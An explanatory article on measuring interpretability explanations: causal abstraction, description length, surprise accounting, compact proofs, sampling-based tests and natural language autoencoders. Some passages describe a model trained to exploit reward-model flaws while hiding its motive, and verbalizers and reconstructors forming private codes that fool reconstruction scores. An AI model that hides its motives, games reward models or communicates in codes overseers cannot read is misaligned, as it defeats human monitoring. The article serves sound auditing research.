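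The problem becomes more severe if the alignment map can be any function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task. The two most important assumptions are that each layer's activations preserve all the information about the input, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some set of activations that leads to it. A sufficiently powerful map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output activations that make the network give that answer. Because the map itself computes the algorithm, the match is not evidence of how the network performs the task.

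In practice, Sutter and colleagues found such maps even for networks that could not do the task. They matched Pythia models with random weights to an algorithm for the IOI task with 100% accuracy.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, though this assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. In the largest model tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a powerful non-linear map was almost perfect from the start. But linear maps also sometimes achieved a higher accuracy than the network itself, which suggests that these maps too can learn part of the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the problem to an old argument in philosophy that almost any physical system can be said to carry out any computation. It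 considers a broader restriction that would allow only natural ways of dividing up a system, though that requires an account of what makes a division natural.

Testing the map on unfamiliar inputs may be more practical. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences containing familiar names. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from the map's training data, as one would expect if the map had memorised names instead of finding a variable that the network uses.

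## How is simplicity measured and weighed against fit?

If explanations were scored only on fit, none could score higher than a copy of the network. Redwood Research therefore tried subtracting a size penalty from causal-scrubbing scores. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a complete record of what the network computes on a given input the "straightforward explanation". By their criteria, this record is valid and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the output it does, but it fails on simplicity and predicts nothing new.

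Scoring simplicity also protects against explanations that fit suspiciously well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use conspiracy theories as a warning. These theories often explain odd details that the official story doesn't and connect seemingly unrelated events, so a score based only on fit would favour them.

### Words, parts, bits and checking time

Words are the easiest thing to count, but a word limit favours vague labels and specialised vocabulary. "Animal" is vaguer than "pet", yet each counts as one word. The three words "the IOI circuit" stand for 26 attention heads and everything Wang and colleagues worked out about them.

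The number of parts in a circuit depends on how finely a researcher divides the network. An attention head counts once as a head but many times as a set of connections. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that counting parts also gives a very complex part the same weight as a very simple one.

Designers of sparse autoencoders usually measure simplicity by how few features are active at once, which can mislead because it ignores the size of the set those features come from. Naming one feature from a set of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while naming one from a set of 30 million takes about 25. A description that uses three features from the small set therefore takes about 30 bits, and one that uses two from the large set takes about 50, even though it has fewer parts. When simplicity is measured by counting active features, researchers can improve their score by enlarging the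 set, which tends to split one sensible feature into several narrow ones. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and other colleagues avoided this splitting by measuring description length in bits instead.

Measuring an explanation in bits puts all of its content on one scale, but the shortest description of a network may be useless as an explanation. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed specifies the whole network. Someone using this program to find out why AlphaZero made a particular move would have to run the entire training process, and would still have only unexplained weights at the end.

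A long string of random digits has no description much shorter than itself, so it counts as complex when measured by description length, although "it's random" conveys everything important about it. A measure called sophistication avoids this by counting only the bits that describe a pattern, not those that pick one example from the many that fit it.

Another option is to count the computing steps needed to check an explanation. This excludes descriptions that are short but slow to unpack, such as the AlphaZero program. But it favours explanations a computer can check quickly, even if a person can't follow them. For a very small network, the check with the fewest steps may be to try every input. Whatever the unit, a total is safer than an average per claim, because padding an explanation with simple claims lowers the average.

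### Adding the two costs together

Measuring both length and fit in bits makes it possible to add them:

Total = L(E) + Σᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

The method statisticians call minimum description length gives an explanation E the score L(E) + Σᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ), and the lowest score is best. Here L(E) is the number of bits needed to state E, and pᵢ is the probability that someone who knows E would have given to the network's actual behaviour on input i. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the score, while a confident mistake adds many bits.

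Suppose a noisier version of the town hall's slash unit fires on about half of 1,000 letters. Without an explanation, recording whether it fires takes 1 bit per letter, because both outcomes are equally likely. Suppose also that the label "fires on letters about tax" takes 20 bits to state in an agreed code and is right about 900 of the letters. A reader who trusts the label to that degree gives each of its predictions a probability of 0.9. Recording the outcome then takes log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, for each correct prediction and log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, for each wrong one. The total for all the letters is 469 bits.

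| Label | Bits to state it | Letters it gets wrong | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Letters about tax | 20 | 100 | 469 | 489 |
| A slash between two digits | 30 | 10 | 81 | 111 |
| A slash between two digits, except in letters over ten pages long | 70 | 8 | 67 | 137 |

The slash label is 10 bits longer than the tax label but saves 388 bits, so it scores much better. The exception adds 40 bits and saves only 14, so including it makes the score worse. With 10,000 letters and the same error rates, the exception would save 136 bits and be worth including. More data can justify a more detailed explanation under a two-part score, because the savings grow while the explanation's length stays the same.

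Ayonrinde and Jaburi use nearly the same formula to define when an explanation is "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They subtract the explanation's complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy. The explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise the result.

### Surprise accounting

A two-part score can also apply to a mechanism. In 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced a method for this:

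Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term measures, in bits, how much must be true of the system for the explanation to apply. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are true, an OR gate does so if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. Each half of the circuit uses seven AND or OR gates to combine the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

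With no explanation, each of those outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

A simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. The total falls to 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one input of each pair passes through a NOT gate, while in later layers either both do or neither does. There are 15 pairs, including the two inputs to the final gate, so this pattern takes 15 bits to describe.

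Paired signals therefore tend to be opposites. In the first layer they always are, so their correlation is −1. The correlation then roughly halves at each layer, because an AND gate paired with an OR gate keeps the signals opposite, two gates of the same kind destroy the relationship, and the explanation doesn't yet cover which gates are paired. The final gate's inputs therefore have a correlation of −0.125, which raises its chance of outputting TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125, or 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 91.17 bits, but the explanation is 15 bits longer, so the total improves by less than a tenth of a bit.

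Wherever the top half of the circuit has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Specifying this takes another 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The explanation is then complete, because paired signals are exact opposites in every layer. One input to the final OR gate is therefore always TRUE, and so is its output.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
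|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

There is probably no better explanation than this, because ARC's researcher built the circuit by choosing one half at random, adding its exact negation and joining the two with an OR. Any further pattern would be an accident. In general, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, even a lookup table can be a good explanation of a network that has memorised facts, if no other explanation has a lower total.

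The number of bits depends on what else the circuit might have been. The OR gate accounts for 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only possibilities and were equally likely. With four equally likely kinds of gate, it would account for 2 bits. The choice of possibilities and their probabilities is arbitrary, which makes the method hard to state formally.

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, but it has to explain the circuit it is given, whereas minimum description length selects a model for the data and can replace the circuit with a simpler one. The data for this circuit are 256 inputs, each with the output TRUE. Their shortest description is a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE or, if it must use these gates, "x₁ OR NOT x₁". This reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit, with 15 AND and OR gates, behaves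 in this way. Similarly, a researcher who applied minimum description length to a neural network's answers could end up with a simple program that reaches the same answers in a different way.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure simplicity and fit separately. They turn an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some value. Fit is better when that value is closer to the true accuracy, and the explanation is simpler when the proof needs fewer arithmetic operations. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation, while proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes none. A good explanation gives a better guarantee for the same amount of computation.

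Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The trained models pay most attention to the largest number and copy it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The order of the numbers and the direct path that bypasses the attention head hardly matter.

Trying all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, takes roughly 2⁴⁷ operations. Gross and colleagues used knowledge of how the models are built to prove that fewer checks are enough. If a model is right on all the relevant sequences containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on those containing more. They then found shorter proofs that never consider three numbers at once, but these give a weaker guarantee.

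| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Consider up to three numbers at once | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Consider up to two numbers at once | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement based on the explanation | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume the worst possible values for the parts that the explanation doesn't cover. An ordinary ablation test gives those parts average values or values taken from other inputs.

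Taking the worst case for each part of a model separately can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the right answer on even-numbered inputs and nothing on odd ones, while another does the reverse. The right answer always gets 10 points, but this kind of proof can't guarantee any of them. A proof that uses what each part depends on can combine the two before looking for the worst case. The refinement in the table does this, and it doubled the guarantee with about the same number of operations.

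More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees. Some of the proofs assume that the attention a number gets depends only on its size. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be higher for those of the 151 models that came closer to meeting this assumption.

But the guarantee also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. Two kinds of proof simplified the direct path in the same way and took about the same number of operations, but one guaranteed an accuracy of 63.3% and the other less than 0.001%, because they bounded the error differently. A poor guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody has found a good way to use it in a proof.

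The approach scales well to longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The proof that considers up to three numbers at once guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

### Why proofs may not scale

Larger networks are a harder problem because small errors accumulate. Even in a one-layer network, when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

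ARC, which funded the project, considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof must cover every way the parts could interact, including interactions incidental to the behaviour. Ruling these out means proving that the network has no hidden structure, and such proofs are hard even in simple cases. One of ARC's examples in 2024 was the digits of π, which look evenly distributed, although mathematicians had not proved that they are.

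ARC's alternative to proof is a heuristic explanation, which assumes there is no hidden structure until someone points it out. For example, this assumption leads to the estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Later discoveries may overturn such an estimate, but it avoids the worst-case assumptions that accumulate in a proof. For the model that finds the largest of several numbers, ARC's heuristic estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the accuracy the proofs guaranteed.

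### Competing with random sampling

A heuristic estimate comes with no guarantee, so it needs a different test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposed in 2025 that an explanation should let us estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, using a similar amount of computation. Sampling N inputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the outputs. For a network that is right 95% of the time, V is 0.0475, so 100 samples typically give an error of about 2 percentage points. The explanation has to be at least that accurate using the computation of 100 runs, and remain at least as accurate as sampling as the computation budget grows.

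An explanation could help most with rare events. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes about 3 million samples, whereas direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

ARC requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", meaning that it must follow from the network's structure and not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose an explanation predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate can correct the prediction only for those 100 inputs and must leave it at 0 for the rest, unless the explanation contains a reason to change it. In 2026, a researcher at ARC acknowledged that the organisation still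 had no clear definition of "mechanistic".

Simplicity plays only a small part in this test. The explanation's length may grow no faster than the network's number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so an explanation could be as long as the network and just as hard to read. ARC accepts this because it intends the explanation for an algorithm, not a person. A length limit also can't prevent an explanation from just stating the average output. To prevent this, ARC requires one explanation to serve for a whole family of questions and picks the test questions at random.

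So far, the best results are for untrained networks with random weights. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method for estimating the behaviour of these networks. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method relies on the weights being random, and ARC had not yet adapted it to trained networks. According to AIcrowd, a competition platform that ran a contest with ARC to find better methods, it also breaks down as networks get deeper.

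### AlgZoo

Even tiny trained networks pose the difficulty. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC had spent the most time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. It assessed three of these by surprise accounting and by comparison with sampling.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Model's accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling | Fully understood? |
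|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient | Probably |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not competitive | No |

ARC counts a model as fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. The smallest model divides its possible inputs into six regions and applies a simple formula with two coefficients in each. The signs of all ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size, account for 14 bits of surprise. Which coefficient is larger in four of the regions adds 4 more. In the other two regions, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits per region. The total is about 40 bits, and ARC thinks training plausibly had to be about that selective. The analysis also predicts an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to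 the measured rate. Estimating it that precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

This explanation is close to brute force, since it goes through the regions one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for much deeper networks such an explanation would take far more bits than the weights. Even for the 32-parameter model, ARC's researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

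They also made some progress with the 432-parameter model, working out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number up to the step before last, and others compute the largest number when one is left out. They extended this idea to design a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one. But most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not use what they knew to produce a competitive estimate of the model's accuracy. Sampling is hard to beat here, since 10,000 runs would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

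The partial account resembles many published circuit explanations, which explain what some parts do and leave others out. Its failure on ARC's test shows that the unexplained neurons matter too much to ignore, even in a network this small. Such an account can still be true and useful, because a researcher can learn what a neuron does without being able to calculate how often the whole network is right.

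### Simplicity among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use their Explanatory Virtues Framework to judge explanations by several qualities rather than a single number. They draw these qualities from four accounts of scientific explanation because they think explanations that have them are more likely to be true. They developed the framework partly in response to a case in which two research groups had produced apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model.

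| Account | Qualities of a good explanation |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | Fits the known data, makes precise predictions and is plausible given background knowledge; explains observations together as well as singly |
| Kuhnian | Is accurate, consistent, broad in scope and simple, and succeeds on new data ("fruitfulness") |
| Deutschian | Is falsifiable and hard to vary |
| Nomological | Appeals to general laws |

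They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important qualities for choosing between valid explanations. They think circuit explanations do well on accuracy and falsifiability, but that researchers usually study one task at a time and rarely connect their circuits to each other or to general principles. Sparse-autoencoder explanations may be too easy to vary, because some features help reconstruct an activation but have little effect on the model's output.

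Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs most highly because the method takes many of these qualities into account at once. It rewards accuracy and simplicity directly. Precise explanations give tighter guarantees than vague ones, and a researcher generally needs an account of the mechanism to get a useful guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models, so researchers can't yet apply the method to the models people use.

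Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework does not specify how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation. They recommend explanations on the Pareto frontier, where improving either accuracy or simplicity means losing some of the other, and say the choice among these depends on the researcher's purpose. They also say that finding an appropriate measure of simplicity is still an open question for interpretability. Compact proofs add a fourth measure, the work needed to check an explanation, to the framework's three.

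### Does simplicity depend on the language?

Even researchers who agree to count bits could disagree about which explanation is simpler, because the count depends on the language they use. English has a short phrase for the days of the week but none for "Tuesdays, prime numbers and the names of rivers". In a language with one word for that mixture and no short phrase for the days of the week, the mixture would be the simpler explanation. This matters in practice because a network may use categories that are awkward to put into English. The choice of possible gates in surprise accounting raises the same problem.

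The usual reply, from the theory of program length, is that changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, because a general-purpose programming language can run programs written in any other with a translator of fixed length. ARC relies on similar reasoning when it treats any type of network as a program for one universal computer, which adds only a constant that depends on the type. Such constants don't grow with the amount of data, but the number of unexplained bits does, so with enough data a real difference in fit will outweigh any change of language.

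For short explanations, though, the constant can change the result. In the town hall example, the slash label beat the tax label by 378 bits and the version with an exception by 26. If a new language changed the relative lengths of the labels by 50 bits, the slash label would still beat the tax label but could lose to the version with an exception. A translator between two real programming languages might take many thousands of bits, far more than any of these labels.

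Another reply is to fix the description language in advance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define description length relative to background knowledge, so "days of the week" is simple for a reader who already knows the days. This makes simplicity depend on the audience, which is reasonable for explanations that people will read. But a label may then score badly because its readers lack a word for something the network represents simply. Scoring the same explanations in several reasonable description languages would show which rankings depend on the choice of language.

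## If an activation can be rebuilt from its description, is the description true?

Two-part scores treat an explanation as a message and rate it higher when it leaves the reader less to learn about the network's behaviour. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, apply a similar idea to a single activation. One model, the verbalizer, describes the activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description.

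Researchers can score a description by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, without knowing what the activation contains. But the score only compares two lists of numbers, so a description can score well even if most of its claims are false.

### Training the two models

Both models start as copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to explain. The activations come from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it, under 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor stops at the same layer and has an extra step that turns its own activation into an estimate of the original.

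If h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared distance between h and R(z):

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

E means the average over many activations and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each. The fraction of variance explained compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

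FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

If guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7. The researchers first scale every activation to the same length, so only its direction matters.

Starting both models as plain copies of the target model worked poorly. The verbalizer had never been trained on an activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. In some early runs the text became garbled even as FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a "warm start". They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be thinking about at each point. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. Claude was given only the text, so its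 summaries were guesses about the activations.

The warm start typically brought FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and is trained to favour those that lead to the smallest reconstruction errors. A penalty for straying too far from the warm-start model helps keep the text readable.

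### Checks with a known answer

Nobody can look up everything an activation contains, but the source text sometimes shows some of what it should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests to check whether the descriptions included such information. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. Lek and colleagues report that the Claude NLAs scored about 78–86% on classifying the source text and 93–98% on picking out its true continuation. The descriptions clearly carry information, although a model that read the source text would probably do well on these tests too.

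Two models that train together might develop a private code in which words don't have their usual meanings. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time. It fell much further when they compressed a description to two or three sentences, but compression also removes information.

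*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports an audit that made similar changes to descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. A reconstruction scores 0 if it is no closer to the right activation than to an unrelated one, and 1 if it is perfect. Reconstructions from unaltered descriptions averaged 0.84.

| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
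| Paraphrase it | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

The score therefore depends mostly on the description's meaning rather than its exact wording. This doesn't show that the description is true, because a paraphrase of a false claim is still false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared descriptions with the sparse-autoencoder features active at the same point. They found strong agreement, but features tend to be broader than the claims in the descriptions. A feature for Korean history, for example, could support a description's theme but couldn't confirm that the text names a particular king.

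Most of the errors are in the details. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims against the source text, it accepted 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those that named an entity and 24% of those about specific details. Any overall average therefore depends on the mix of general and specific claims. Many of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

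The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both patterns were too noisy to identify the false claims in any one description. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although it might be expected to fall if true claims help more. In Lek and colleagues' reruns on smaller models, the share rose.

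The descriptions also helped in a task where the researchers knew something about the model itself. They took a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Its training data included fabricated research claiming, for instance, that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The model had learned to act on many of these preferences while hiding why. An auditing agent had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

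This shows that an NLA can help an investigator find a true explanation, but not that the explanation came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the fabricated research. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later one didn't include reward models. The NLA helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not those that could search only the pretraining documents, which included the fabricated research.

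### Starting from false descriptions

The warm-start summaries are guesses, so the finished descriptions might come more from Claude than from the activations. In 2026, researchers tested this by retraining an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B with deliberately spoiled summaries.

The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Reinforcement learning removed it from the descriptions in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps, because the sentence was the same for every activation and so took up limited space without helping to reconstruct any of them. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, the share of descriptions mentioning the city fell to 0.6% within 200 steps.

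False statements about the text were much harder to remove. The researchers asked Claude to write summaries that were related to each passage but entirely false. One passage advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, and Claude wrote that the craft had originated in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one NLA on these summaries and a control on normal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new passages, and could give partial credit.

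| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The researchers called the true claims "plausible", but they were measuring accuracy about the text, not how convincing the claims looked.

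The NLA that started from false summaries ended with almost the same FVE as the control, even though fewer than one in 100 of its claims were true. In the control, reinforcement learning raised FVE while the share of true claims fell by almost two-thirds. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than the control, but its claims were much more accurate. The experiment with false summaries used a small model and a fifth of the documents in the original training setup, so the exact rates may not apply to larger systems.

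One possible cause is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true statements. Even the false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the final paragraph of a description usually concerns that word. Earlier work had found that removing this paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two made little difference. An NLA trained on final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. In a separate experiment on Qwen3 8B, a small penalty for length shortened the descriptions by 28% without reducing FVE, and a larger one shortened them by about 40% and reduced FVE by only 0.015. Much of the text in an ordinary description may therefore contribute almost nothing to its score.

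The other possibility is that the false claims carry information. Claude might tend to invent one kind of falsehood for passages about crafts and another for recipes. A reconstructor could then learn that "Portuguese fishing villages" indicates a traditional craft, even if the claim is false. Something similar happens in subliminal learning, where a model picks up another model's preference for an animal by training on numbers the other model generated.

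Both causes could operate at once. A length penalty might remove false claims that are useless, but training rewards keeping those that help the reconstructor recognise the subject. Deleting related false claims damages the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that some false claims do help.

### Flipping claims one at a time

Deleting a claim also removes any hint it gives about the subject. The audit in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* used a more precise test. It changed one claim to a false alternative, left the rest of the description alone and recorded how far the score fell:

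Drop = score of the original description − score with one claim flipped

If the drop exceeds a threshold, the audit counts the claim as "grounded", meaning that the reconstruction depends on it, though the claim may still be false.

The audit covered 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen2.5 7B NLA. Only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. For almost all of the claims, replacing the stated detail with a wrong one made little difference to the score.

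This required precise edits. One model tested as an editor changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of cases. Its other edits mostly rewrote nearby text too, and these extra changes inflated the share of claims counted as grounded about sevenfold. The audit used a different editor, which got 99.3% of its edits right.

The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test often misses information that is in the activation. In one control, where the activation was known to contain a topic, the method recovered it only 28% of the time. The test could also miss a fact that appears twice in a description, since flipping one mention leaves the other in place.

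Many specific details may be missing from the activation or hard to read from it. After correcting for chance, simple linear decoders recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and the general subject with about 18%. A verbalizer that has learned to write detailed summaries then has to fill in details it can't read.

To know exactly what an activation could contain, the researcher also trained small models on stories built from a template. Each story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point after the object but before the activity, so it couldn't contain the activity or the ending. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA described her as being at a market with a mirror, and its description still scored 0.94.

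| Word in the description | True of the story? | Drop when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
| paint | No | 0.14 |
| shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. Similar codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

A test with an independent reconstructor, which had never seen this verbalizer's descriptions, showed that the codes were private. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the words in the coded positions were grounded, compared with 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims that had been grounded remained so, which means the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at using descriptions. These codes appeared in the template stories, and the audit doesn't attribute the released NLA's false claims to them. But the experiment shows that standard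 training can produce such codes unintentionally.

Rewarding the released NLA's verbalizer directly for grounded claims led it to restructure its sentences, which raised the reward, but the independent audit found no improvement. Choosing the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

Changing the target model worked better. The researcher trained it alongside simple predictors so that chosen facts stayed easy to read from its activations. In the template stories, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, 44% of the words the verbalizer reported from the text were correct, compared with 6% without this training. However, the method requires retraining the target model and covers only the facts chosen in advance. It also shows only that the model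 stores a fact, which doesn't establish that the model uses it.

### Identifying an activation or describing what it does

Readers can check claims about the source text themselves, so an NLA would be most useful for claims they can't check, such as a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction doesn't support such claims.

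A description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second describes what it does. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, deleting the second won't change the score. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not change the score either. If such a claim does affect the reconstruction, the score measures only whether it brings the result closer to the original activation.

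"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas, the two descriptions would score equally. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the Texas features with California ones. The explanation predicted that the model would then say "Sacramento", and it would have failed if the model had not.

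The loss formula supports this argument because it contains only the activation and its reconstruction, and nothing about the later layers that use the activation. If two models had identical activations at one layer but used them differently, the same description would score equally well for both.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a released NLA's reconstructor can tell true descriptions from false ones as well as it can match descriptions to activations. The test used the reconstructor to decide which of two descriptions better matched an activation. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternative described an activation from a different conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false. The second result comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard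 error of 6.7 points, so it is not clearly better than chance.

The reason probably wasn't a private code, since the reconstruction barely changed when an unrelated model rewrote the description. But Denamganaï treated the NLA's original description as the true one, and NLA descriptions usually contain false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two inaccurate descriptions. The test also altered only claims about the conversation, so it gives no evidence on claims about the model's reasoning.

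Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction, but they also test whether editing a description changes the model's output as expected. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

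In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference in the rebuilt activations. This made odd answers more common than steering in a random direction did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the result is harder to explain as the model repeating an inserted word. But the model's behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

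Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments connect the activation to the model's choice, but they argue that the activation might still be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since all three could respond to steering in the same way. Adding a direction that means "penalty" could change the answer even if the original activation had never represented a reward. The experiments therefore support the claim that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model more strongly than the claim that the original description was true.

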